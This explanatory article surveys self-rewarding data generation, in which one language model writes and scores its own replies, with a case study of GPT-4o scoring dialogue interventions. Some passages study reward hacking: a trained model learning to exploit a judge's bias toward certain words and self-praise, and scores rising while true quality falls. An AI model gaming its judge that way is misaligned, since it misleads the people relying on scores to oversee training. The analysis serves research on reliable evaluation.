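# Self-rewarding data generation for dialogue: one model that labels, intervenes and scores on a 1–10 scale

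## What self-rewarding data generation is

Self-rewarding data generation is a method of producing training data for language models. One model writes several replies to the same prompt and scores them, and the scores determine which replies a later training step treats as better or worse. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) named the method and applied it to a general-purpose assistant. Other researchers have since applied it to mathematical reasoning, models that handle images, and conversation among several people. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) describes an example involving group conversation, in which a team at Colorado State University had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and score remarks that might help people working on a puzzle notice that they disagree.

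The method saves most of the cost of human labelling. Its weakness is that only the model that wrote the text scores it, so the model can miss flaws in its own writing.

Three roles help distinguish these systems. The *generator* writes the candidates, the *judge* scores or compares them, and the *trained model* is the one whose weights change as a result. In every self-rewarding system, the same model is both generator and judge, and it may or may not also be the trained model.

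### Preference pairs and reward models

Developers usually build an assistant by pretraining a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tuning it on examples of good replies. Writing good examples takes expertise, and it is often easier to pick the better of two replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason later work turned from demonstrations to comparisons. This comparison data consists of *preference pairs*, each with two replies to the same context, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred.

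In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. The reward model is a network that takes a context x and a reply y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers commonly relate these numbers to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which reply y₁ beats reply y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies with a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data.

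### The shortage of labels for group dialogue

Nath and colleagues study the *frictive state*, a point in a dialogue where participants hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task, and the *friction intervention*, an utterance that prompts participants to re-examine their beliefs without giving them the answer. For example, someone might ask why the others are so sure of a block's weight. Public preference datasets mostly consist of single requests with single replies, so Nath and colleagues needed different data.

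Such utterances are sparse, and recordings that contain them are expensive to make. For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) recruited mainly crowd workers, at two dollars each, to solve a logic puzzle first alone and then in a group chat. They discarded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few participants, and published 500 dialogues with 14,003 utterances. Of these utterances, 1,739 (about three and a half per dialogue) are "probing", meaning that they provoke discussion without adding new information. Three annotators labelled 41 of the dialogues to measure agreement and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on this top-level distinction (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). Karadzhov and colleagues call annotation "an expensive, time-consuming, and non-trivial endeavour".

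The second corpus in the Colorado State work, the Weights Task Dataset, is much smaller. It contains 170 minutes of video of ten groups of three people working out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale, according to *How Good is Automatic Segmentation as a Multimodal Discourse Annotation Aid?* (2023). Nath and colleagues found an average of four natural friction interventions per group, or about forty in the whole corpus.

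There is little else to draw on. In *Automatic Analysis of Collaboration Through Human Conversational Data Resources*, Yu, Boritchev and Clavel (2026) looked for open recordings, made since 2005, of people collaborating on a task, with annotations of the collaboration itself. They list thirteen, one of which is not yet public. The longest is 100 hours, and five are under five hours each. Many classroom recordings are not released because of privacy concerns. Yu and colleagues still consider manual annotation the most reliable for this material.

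Even a fully annotated transcript yields no preference pairs, because it records only what somebody said at a given moment, and a pair also needs an alternative and a judgment of which is better. Silence is also hard to interpret. Nath and colleagues point out that people may not notice a frictive state, or may notice it and decide that it does not impede the task.

### The model as judge

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the use of models as labellers to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. The 2022 paper on that method also introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias". This suggests checking a model's labels for a bias they all share, because it would not average out over many labels as noise does.

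A developer turns a language model into a judge by writing a prompt that describes what counts as good and asks for a comparison or a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave early evidence that this can work for chatbots. In its tests, strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

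*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels. Human raters preferred the models trained on AI labels to a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels the figures were 73% and 64%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

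One variant has the judge rate each reply from 1 to 10 instead of comparing pairs. The score is not the single number the judge prints but the average of all ten ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each: s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i|y, x). In the helpful-dialogue version of this experiment, the judge was the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as the model at the start of training, and human raters preferred the trained model to the baseline 66% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that a model's scores for its own replies can carry usable information, because people did the final rating.

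The judge need not be related to the generator. For UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, several models wrote four replies to each prompt and GPT-4 scored them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a version reduced to pairs, UltraFeedback (binarized), in which the reply with the highest overall score is preferred over one picked at random from the other three. In all these cases, the developers replace the probability that a person would prefer y₁ to y₂ with the probability that a model would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares the textbook's main title, describes the substitution this way and identifies two key questions: how closely the proxy matches human judgment, and how its bias affects later training.

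### From scores to a loss

Whoever supplies the labels, the training step is often Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for distance from a reference model. For any given reward, the best model under that goal has a known form: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each reply by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r expresses the reward through the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on x. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same x, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in the language models' own probabilities:

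$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } g(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs and |𝒟| the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over all pairs.
- x is the context, y_w the preferred ("winning") reply and y_l the dispreferred ("losing") one.
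- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the trained model, with weights θ, gives to reply y.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the trained model from before this step.
- g(x, y) is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for reply y. It is positive if the trained model gives the reply a higher probability than the reference model does.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained model back.
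- σ is the logistic function, as above.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the dispreferred one, the expression inside σ rises to about 0.139 and the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626.

The judge's scores determine which reply is y_w and which is y_l, but they don't appear in the DPO loss. The loss has the same form for a pair scored 9 and 2 as for a pair scored 7 and 6. DPO does give some pairs more weight than others during training, but that weight depends on how wrongly the model being trained currently orders the two replies.

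The *score gap*, the difference between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred replies, can therefore affect training only through which pairs are selected, but that can still matter a good deal. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test with image generators in which DPO on the pairs with the largest gaps converged faster and ended with better results than DPO on all pairs, while DPO on the pairs with the smallest gaps improved slowly. This selection helps only to the extent that a large gap reflects a real difference in quality.

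Scoring errors do damage at this stage only if they reverse the order of the replies within a pair. A judge that adds two points to every reply leaves the order unchanged, but one that gives a bonus for length can reverse it when the weaker reply is longer.

### The proposal of January 2024

Yuan and colleagues joined these parts into a loop. They argued that the amount and quality of human preference data limit RLHF, and that its reward model stops learning once the language model's training begins. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B (M₀) on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade a reply, which produced M₁. For each new prompt, M₁ wrote four replies and graded each one three times from 0 to 5, following instructions to add points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The replies with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair,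 unless they tied. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M₂, which then wrote and graded the data for M₃. Yuan and colleagues hoped the model would get better at grading as it got better at writing, since both involve following instructions. People still supplied the seed examples and the grading scheme. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that many later methods of this type also depend on people. These methods dispense with preference labels at some point in the loop but keep a supervised start, human-written prompts or a human-defined format for judging.

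The idea is still in use. In *SIGMA* (October 2026), a model computes rewards by acting as its own judge. For the rubric part of the reward, it judges each criterion in a separate call and averages the yes-or-no verdicts.

### One pass or many rounds

The term "self-rewarding" now refers to two arrangements. In *iterative self-rewarding*, which Yuan and colleagues proposed, a model trains on its own scored outputs, and the updated model generates and scores the next round. In *one-pass self-rewarding*, a fixed large model generates and scores a dataset once, and a smaller model learns from the result. Nath and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues for their "self-rewarding" approach, but their pipeline is one-pass, because GPT-4o's weights never change and the rewards are used to train a different model.

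| | Iterative self-rewarding | One-pass self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Current version of the model | Fixed large model |
| Judge | The same version | The same fixed model |
| Trained model | The same model, which becomes the next generator and judge | A different, smaller model |
| Drift over rounds | Possible | Not possible, as there is one round |
| Inherited bias | Possible | Possible |

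Drift can occur only if the scores feed back into the judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalises the loop as a chain in which each round's model supplies the reward used to produce the next, with no outside signal after the start. An error in one round's scores can then affect the next round's judge. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a form of this in reinforcement learning, where the model over-rewards its high-confidence mistakes, and increasingly so as training continues. The result is *reward inflation*, a rise in assigned scores without a matching rise in quality on an independent measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies the 2024 method as both the first widely noted recursive training loop and the origin of the characteristic failure of such loops.

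A model's traits can drift when it is repeatedly fine-tuned on its own outputs, but they don't always. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that this process mostly did not amplify traits. Amplification did occur under DPO, but it disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. This suggests that the risk comes from starting each round with the weights from the previous one.

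Even without a repeated training loop, the trained model can inherit biases from both the generator that wrote its training text and the judge that ranked it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe how a model picks up features such as style, format and wording from the generator it learns from, and how a judge related to that generator then scores the model's outputs higher than their quality warrants. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

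*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and *family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models. When the judge wrote both replies in a pair, self-preference doesn't necessarily affect the ranking, since raising both scores equally leaves their order unchanged. It matters more when the judge compares its own text with text from elsewhere. In one-pass pipelines, the problem extends to testing. If GPT-4o wrote and scored the training data and another GPT model grades the trained model, a high grade may partly reflect a style that the trained model picked up from GPT-4o.

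## What theory says about self-assigned scores

A judge's score combines the quality of a reply with the judge's errors. Some errors change each time the judge scores the reply and others recur, and the two kinds affect training differently. A simple model writes the score as a sum:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

- q is the true quality of the reply on the judge's scale, for instance the average rating that many careful people would give it.
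- b is bias, the part of the error that recurs whenever the same judge scores the same reply.
- ε is noise, the part that changes from one scoring to the next and averages out to zero. Its standard deviation, σ, is its typical size in points.

The examples below set σ to one point, which is realistic for a scale of 1 to 10. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade their own and one another's answers to 80 two-turn questions on that scale. After separating out the variation due to the question, to chance in writing the answer and to each judge's general leniency, they found a remaining standard deviation of about 0.75 to 1.2 points, depending on which model had written the answers. Part of this remainder is a judge's consistent reaction to particular questions or answers, which counts as bias here, so the noise alone is probably somewhat smaller.

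### How often a pair comes out in the wrong order

Take two replies, A and B, where A is better by d points. The judge scores each reply k times and averages the results. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one scoring to the next, the judge ranks B above A with probability

$$\Pr(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d + b_A - b_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2/k}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a true difference of one point, equal biases and one score per reply, this is Φ(−0.71), or about 24%. Averaging five scores per reply cuts it to about 6%.

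Averaging does not change bias. In the table, the true difference stays at one point, and the weaker reply's score gets a bonus, perhaps because the reply is longer.

| Bonus for the weaker reply | 1 score each | 5 scores each | 25 scores each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 points | 36% | 21% | 4% |
| 1.5 points | 64% | 79% | 96% |

In the last row, the bonus is larger than the real difference, so extra scoring makes the right order less likely by removing the noise that sometimes produced it by chance.

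Noise and bias also affect the trained model differently. If noise reverses 24% of the pairs, the reversals have no common direction, and the other 76% still pull the model towards better replies. When a length bonus reverses the same share, all the reversals favour longer text, and the model can learn to prefer it.

The benefit of averaging depends on the scores being independent. A judge that always outputs its most likely rating will give the same number five times, which is no more informative than giving it once.

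### Wide gaps between equal candidates

A pipeline that pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest, like Yuan and colleagues' pipeline, will produce a score gap even when all the candidates are equally good. With six such candidates and scoring noise of σ = 1, the highest score is on average 1.27 points above the true quality and the lowest is 1.27 points below it, so the expected gap is about 2.5 points. The gap exceeds four points in about one in twenty sets of six.

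Statisticians call the overstatement of the top score the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculate what share of the top candidate's lead over the average is real. If the candidates' real quality has variance v and each score has noise variance σ², that share is v/(v + σ²). Averaging k scores per candidate divides the noise variance by k. The table applies this to the gap between the highest and lowest of six candidates.

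| Standard deviation of real quality | Scores per candidate | Expected score gap | Expected gap in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

A score gap of 2.8 can occur when the real gap is 0.6 or 2.3, so the size of the score gap alone can't establish a real difference. Scoring the same candidates again can help by estimating how much of the spread is noise.

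Choosing the extremes is still sensible where quality does vary. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of one point, the judge puts two randomly chosen candidates in the wrong order about 25% of the time, but the highest- and lowest-scoring of six only about 6% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that image generators learned faster from the pairs with the largest gaps.

Real ratings are usually whole numbers between fixed limits, so they can't follow a normal distribution exactly. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, give bounds that hold for any distribution. For six candidates with unbiased scores and σ = 1, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most 1.58 points if the noise is independent, and by at most 2.04 if the errors may be positively correlated.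 The figure of 1.27 for normal noise is therefore not the worst case. However, the overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good, as in the example. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, in a related setting, that real differences between the candidates can only reduce it.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and scoring each version on both a small set of questions and a larger held-out set. With 16 questions in the small set, the best version's real lead over the average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Selection has the same effect in a self-rewarding pipeline, although the noise there comes from the judge rather than from having few questions.

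### What cancels within a pair

Training on pairs uses only the order of two scores, so only the difference between them matters:

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

When one model wrote both replies, a constant bonus for its own style is part of both b_A and b_B, so it cancels. General leniency also cancels, and it can be large. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 7.9 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.6 with Gemini 3 Flash. A constant difference of that size does not affect the comparison within a pair if the same judge scores both replies.

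Leniency stops canceling out near the top of the scale. A judge that adds three points to replies worth 8 and 9 has to give both a 10, so the difference between them disappears. Cancellation also doesn't help a pipeline that keeps every reply above a fixed score, because leniency lets weaker replies through.

A bonus for a particular feature cancels only when both replies have that feature to the same degree. If a judge adds one point for every 50 words, a 120-word reply gains 1.4 points over a 50-word reply, enough to reverse a real difference of one point. Similarly, if a language model's scores rise with the probability it assigns to a text, stock phrases score higher than unusual ones even when the same model wrote both. This could matter for friction interventions, because a generic request to double-check everything is probably more predictable than a pointed question about one block.

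The bonus has no effect if the candidates never differ in the feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built one known bias at a time into a judge and trained a model on its scores. The model learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets tested. It exploited biases towards a certain tone and towards a certain format on only one dataset each. The proposed explanation is that the tone or format was rare in the other dataset, so the model seldom produced it and had little chance to discover the reward.

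Comparing models raises a similar problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction for a judge's errors may fit one model better than another, which makes a comparison more fragile than an estimate for a single model.

### Errors that pass from the label to the score

The model above treats each score as a separate measurement. But in the Colorado State pipeline, GPT-4o identifies the frictive state, writes the interventions and scores them, so the three outputs are not independent.

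If two people disagree about the weight of the blue block but the model labels the disagreement as being about the red one, it will write questions about the red block and score them highly because they fit that label. A candidate question about the blue block would get a low score as irrelevant. The error doesn't cancel within the pair, because it raises one score and lowers the other. Averaging repeated scores won't remove it either if each scoring starts from the same wrong label.

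A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose the data contains 1,000 moments, each with two possible readings. The labeller and the judge each misread 100 of them, and the judge approves an intervention whenever its reading matches the label.

| How the judge's errors relate to the labeller's | Interventions approved | Approved despite a misread state |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
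| The judge repeats 60 of the 100 | 920 | 60 (6.5%) |
| The judge repeats all 100 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

The judge is equally accurate in each row. As its errors become more like the labeller's, it approves more interventions and catches fewer mistakes, so a high approval rate is weak evidence when one model does both jobs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives evidence of this mechanism between different models. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. Errors are likely to overlap more when the judge and generator share all their weights, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats correlated bias in that case as a general failure of closed loops. One precaution is to include measures that involve no judge, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of a model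 trained on its own judgments of moral arguments, does for its main finding. Another is to have a person or an unrelated model read the dialogue without seeing the first model's label.

### Harmless and harmful inflation

According to these results, reward inflation is harmless for training when all scores rise by the same amount and none reaches the top of the scale, but harmful when scores rise with something other than quality, such as length, familiar wording or agreement with a misread label. Selection also creates apparent inflation, because the average score of the chosen replies overstates their quality even if the judge is unbiased.

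Skalse and colleagues make a similar distinction in a formal definition. As *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) restates it, a stand-in for the true reward is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A score equal to quality plus a constant meets this condition, but quality plus a length bonus doesn't, because a model can gain more by adding words than it loses by making the reply worse.

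A rising average score fits either kind. One check is to rescore a fixed set of old replies with the latest judge. If those scores have also risen, the judge has become more lenient. If only the new replies score higher, either they are better or the model has learned what earns points, and telling which requires an independent measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used accuracy on reasoning problems, which eventually fell sharply while the self-assigned reward kept rising.

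### The 2026 guarantees for iterative self-rewarding

Fu and colleagues prove guarantees for a loop with many rounds, but for a different reward. At round t they define it as

$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

The self-assigned score analyzed here is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to the reply. Nobody prompts the model for a rating, and the formula has no term for quality.

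In each round, the model writes pairs of replies to a set of prompts. Training then fits the next model with a squared-error variant of DPO, which uses the size of the reward difference as well as its sign. If the fit is exact, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to one. If a model gives three possible replies probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three, even if it is the worst of the three.

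Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They analysed the same reward for a single round of training and describe it as "stylized". Fu and colleagues extend the analysis to repeated rounds, under these assumptions:

- The class of models that training can reach contains the exact solution to the training objective.
- β is small, at most of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs per round.
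- The model's most likely reply always has at least some minimum probability c, on every prompt and in every round.
- The most likely reply is always ahead of the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least γ.

The main theorem then states that, with high probability,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\Big[\,c^{-1/2}+\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\Big]\cdot\frac{n^{-1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta}$$

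- π_T is the model after T rounds, and y*_T is its own most likely reply to the prompt x.
- The left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives that reply a probability of 1 − δ or less. A small value means that the model nearly always has one strongly favoured reply.
- κ₀ measures how undecided the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely reply. If that probability is always 50%, κ₀ is 2.
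- The sign ≲ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

For example, let n = 10,000, c = 0.25 and γ = δ = 0.5. If we ignore the omitted factors, the first term in the brackets contributes 8%, and each extra round divides the second term by about seven. After a few rounds, the model would assign more than half the probability to its favourite reply on at least 92% of prompts.

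Fu and colleagues interpret the second term as the influence of a poor starting model and conclude that repetition overcomes it exponentially fast. For a single round, by contrast, they prove that in some hard cases the failure rate is at least of the order of √(κ₀ log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of models in the class. The definition of c weakens this contrast. Because c is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, so the part that fades is at most half of the bound. An undecided starting model still affects the first term through c.

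The bound is also weak for long replies. A reply of 100 tokens (word pieces), each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about one in 38,000. With c set to that value and the other numbers unchanged, the right side is close to 800%, so it places no limit on the share of prompts, which can't exceed 100% anyway.

Another theorem covers linear softmax models, in which a reply's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. For these models, the bound also grows with the number of features, unless most of the variation lies in a few directions. Fu and colleagues leave extending the theory to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

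The proofs show only that the model concentrates on the reply to which it already assigns the highest probability. If that reply is wrong, the model becomes confidently wrong. Whether likely replies are also good has to be tested, and Huang and colleagues found that they often are in reasoning tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, correct answers from the small model Phi3.5-Mini had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Choosing the most likely of 50 samples often improved accuracy across seven models and six tasks. Self-training can't create new information, and Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge that is already in the model but hard to use during generation.

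### What carries over to a prompted score

A judge scoring from 1 to 10 can give a 9 to a reply the generator would rarely write and a 3 to the one it would most likely write. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the loop of Yuan and colleagues, even though Fu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why that method succeeds. Huang and colleagues treat models acting as judges as another form of self-reward, and they consider such methods among those that are harder to analyse.

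The sharpening result applies loosely to one part of a prompted score. To the extent that a judge gives extra points for likely wording, repeated training will make the model use its usual phrases even more often.

The need for good candidates also applies to interventions. Huang and colleagues show that the simplest form of sharpening depends on the starting model giving good replies enough probability, since training can only favour what the model samples. If one intervention in ten is good, a set of six contains at least one good intervention only 47% of the time; otherwise, even a perfect judge can only pick the least bad one.

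### Loops that get worse

According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a model that only imitates its own outputs does not change if the sample is unlimited. It can deteriorate if the sample is finite. Using scores to select which outputs the model imitates steers its training, so errors in the scores affect how it changes.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyze majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and each reply earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. They prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability can rise to at most 64% after one round and 83%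 after two. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. Only three answers changed between right and wrong. On the other 22 problems, training strengthened the model's initial tendency. They also found that rewarding a reply's raw probability led to very short replies, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The log-probability in Fu and colleagues' theorem ranks replies in the same order, so it also favours short replies. He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods, such as that of Yuan and colleagues, from their analysis.

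*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup closer to a pipeline with a fixed judge. An outside verifier accepts or rejects synthetic data, and a model trains on what remains. The paper proves that, in linear regression with growing samples, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs, which equals the truth only if the verifier is unbiased. Suppose that the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 1 and the model starts at −3. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's centre, the model moves to −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. Its error shrinks for two rounds and then grows towards 1, so an experiment stopped after two rounds would show only improvement.

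Yi and colleagues find that a single round of filtering makes the result less variable but can pull it towards the verifier's bias. Filtering helps when it reduces variability more than it adds bias. One-pass self-rewarding faces a comparable trade-off, though their analysis is of linear regression, which is very different from ranking dialogue replies.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general limit, showing that no automatic check can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. For any such check, there is a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness or hiding the check's code doesn't fix this. The result is a worst case over all possible programs, and it doesn't rule out useful checks or apply to checks that consult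 a person. It has little direct bearing on a friction intervention, which is text and can't run its judge.

Their second result shows, without any such trick, that a measured score can rise while the true score falls. For example, a test might have ten tasks and a time limit. The first program solves all ten tasks but too slowly to score, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update solves one more task in time but stops solving another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though the test correctly registered an improvement each time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally checking with a longer time limit. A judge that reads only the intervention has a similar blind spot, and the equivalent of a longer limit would be to let the conversation continue and assess what the group does next.

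## How reliable the scores are: repeated scoring and human checks

A judge's scores are useful for training if the judge gives similar scores each time and people mostly agree with how those scores rank the replies. Researchers test repeatability by having the judge score the same text several times, and agreement by comparing its choices with human ones. Repeatability alone isn't enough, because a judge that gives every long reply a 9 is consistent but often wrong.

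### The scores in the friction data

Nath and colleagues used GPT-4o to make three sets of preference pairs. They drew one from DeliData and one from the Weights Task transcripts. For the third, GPT-4o wrote new conversations about the weights, playing all three participants.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, dispreferred | Mean length in tokens, preferred / dispreferred |
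|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliData | 6,238 before copying | 8.03 | 3.96 | 24.0 / 24.0 |
| Weights Task, original | 4,299 (used only for testing) | 8.36 | 6.35 | 16.9 / 17.1 |
| Weights Task, simulated | 56,689 | 8.48 | 6.01 | 21.2 / 15.9 |

GPT-4o gave mostly high scores in the simulated set. It wrote six interventions for each frictive state, and Nath and colleagues paired the lowest-scoring one with every one that scored higher. The averages in the table give a mean of about 8 for all six. The lowest of the six averaged 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.88, so GPT-4o seldom used the bottom half of the scale.

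For DeliData and the original Weights Task, Nath and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write one "preferred" and one "less preferred" intervention for each state, with a one-sentence rationale and a score for each. GPT-4o had therefore ranked the two interventions before it scored either. The scores probably follow the labels, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-4o would rate the same two texts without labels. Human agreement with the ranking also partly tests whether GPT-4o can deliberately write a worse intervention.

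In the simulated set, GPT-4o had to rank its six interventions by effectiveness and give each a score from 1 to 10. If all six were equally good and the scoring noise were one point, as in the earlier calculations, the lowest score would still be about 1.5 points below the average of the other five. The actual gap is about 2.5 points. The larger gap may reflect real differences, but a model that has to rank six texts will spread out its scores even if the texts hardly differ.

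None of the prompts for these three datasets explains the difference between a 5 and an 8. GPT-4o wrote and scored the interventions in a single call at a temperature of 1, which means it sampled each word instead of always choosing the most likely one.

The logic puzzle in DeliData uses cards marked with letters and numbers, and Nath and colleagues then enlarged the DeliData set from 6,238 pairs to 68,618 by swapping those letters and numbers for others. That is exactly eleven times as many, so a pair in the wrong order probably appears eleven times in training. The copies don't average out noise, because they all repeat the same judgment.

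*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) reports the same average scores and final number of DeliData pairs, but describes a different procedure. In this version, GPT-4o played the participants, replied to each candidate intervention and scored it for its effect on the group's progress. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates then formed a pair. Such scores would have a better basis because they take some account of what happens after the intervention. However, this version starts from 6,000 pairs, which doesn't divide evenly into the final total, so it is unclear which procedure produced the published averages.

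### Scoring the same text again

The evidence on repeatability comes from other tasks. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.748, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the solutions, so 1 would mean that rescoring changes nothing. If the errors are independent, averaging improves it according to

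$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

- R is the reliability of one score.
- k is the number of scores in the average.
- R_k is the reliability of that average.

With R = 0.748, two scores give 0.86 and five give 0.94, the figure Gemini's scores in fact reached.

A reliability figure doesn't transfer directly from one task to another, because it depends on how much the texts differ. If the noise stays the same but the standard deviation of the candidates' real quality halves, the reliability of a single score falls from 0.75 to about 0.43. Six interventions that one model writes for the same moment in a conversation are probably more alike than 20 solutions to a hard engineering problem, unless the model deliberately makes some of them worse.

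Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran each of three open-weight models as a judge three times with identical prompts and settings. In one test, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In another, they compared two chatbots' MT-Bench conversations and chose the better one or a tie. The table gives repeatability as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The accuracy columns show how well the summary judgments matched human labels.

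| Judge | Repeatability, summaries | Repeatability, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored coherence and factual accuracy fairly consistently, but all three judges scored fluency erratically.

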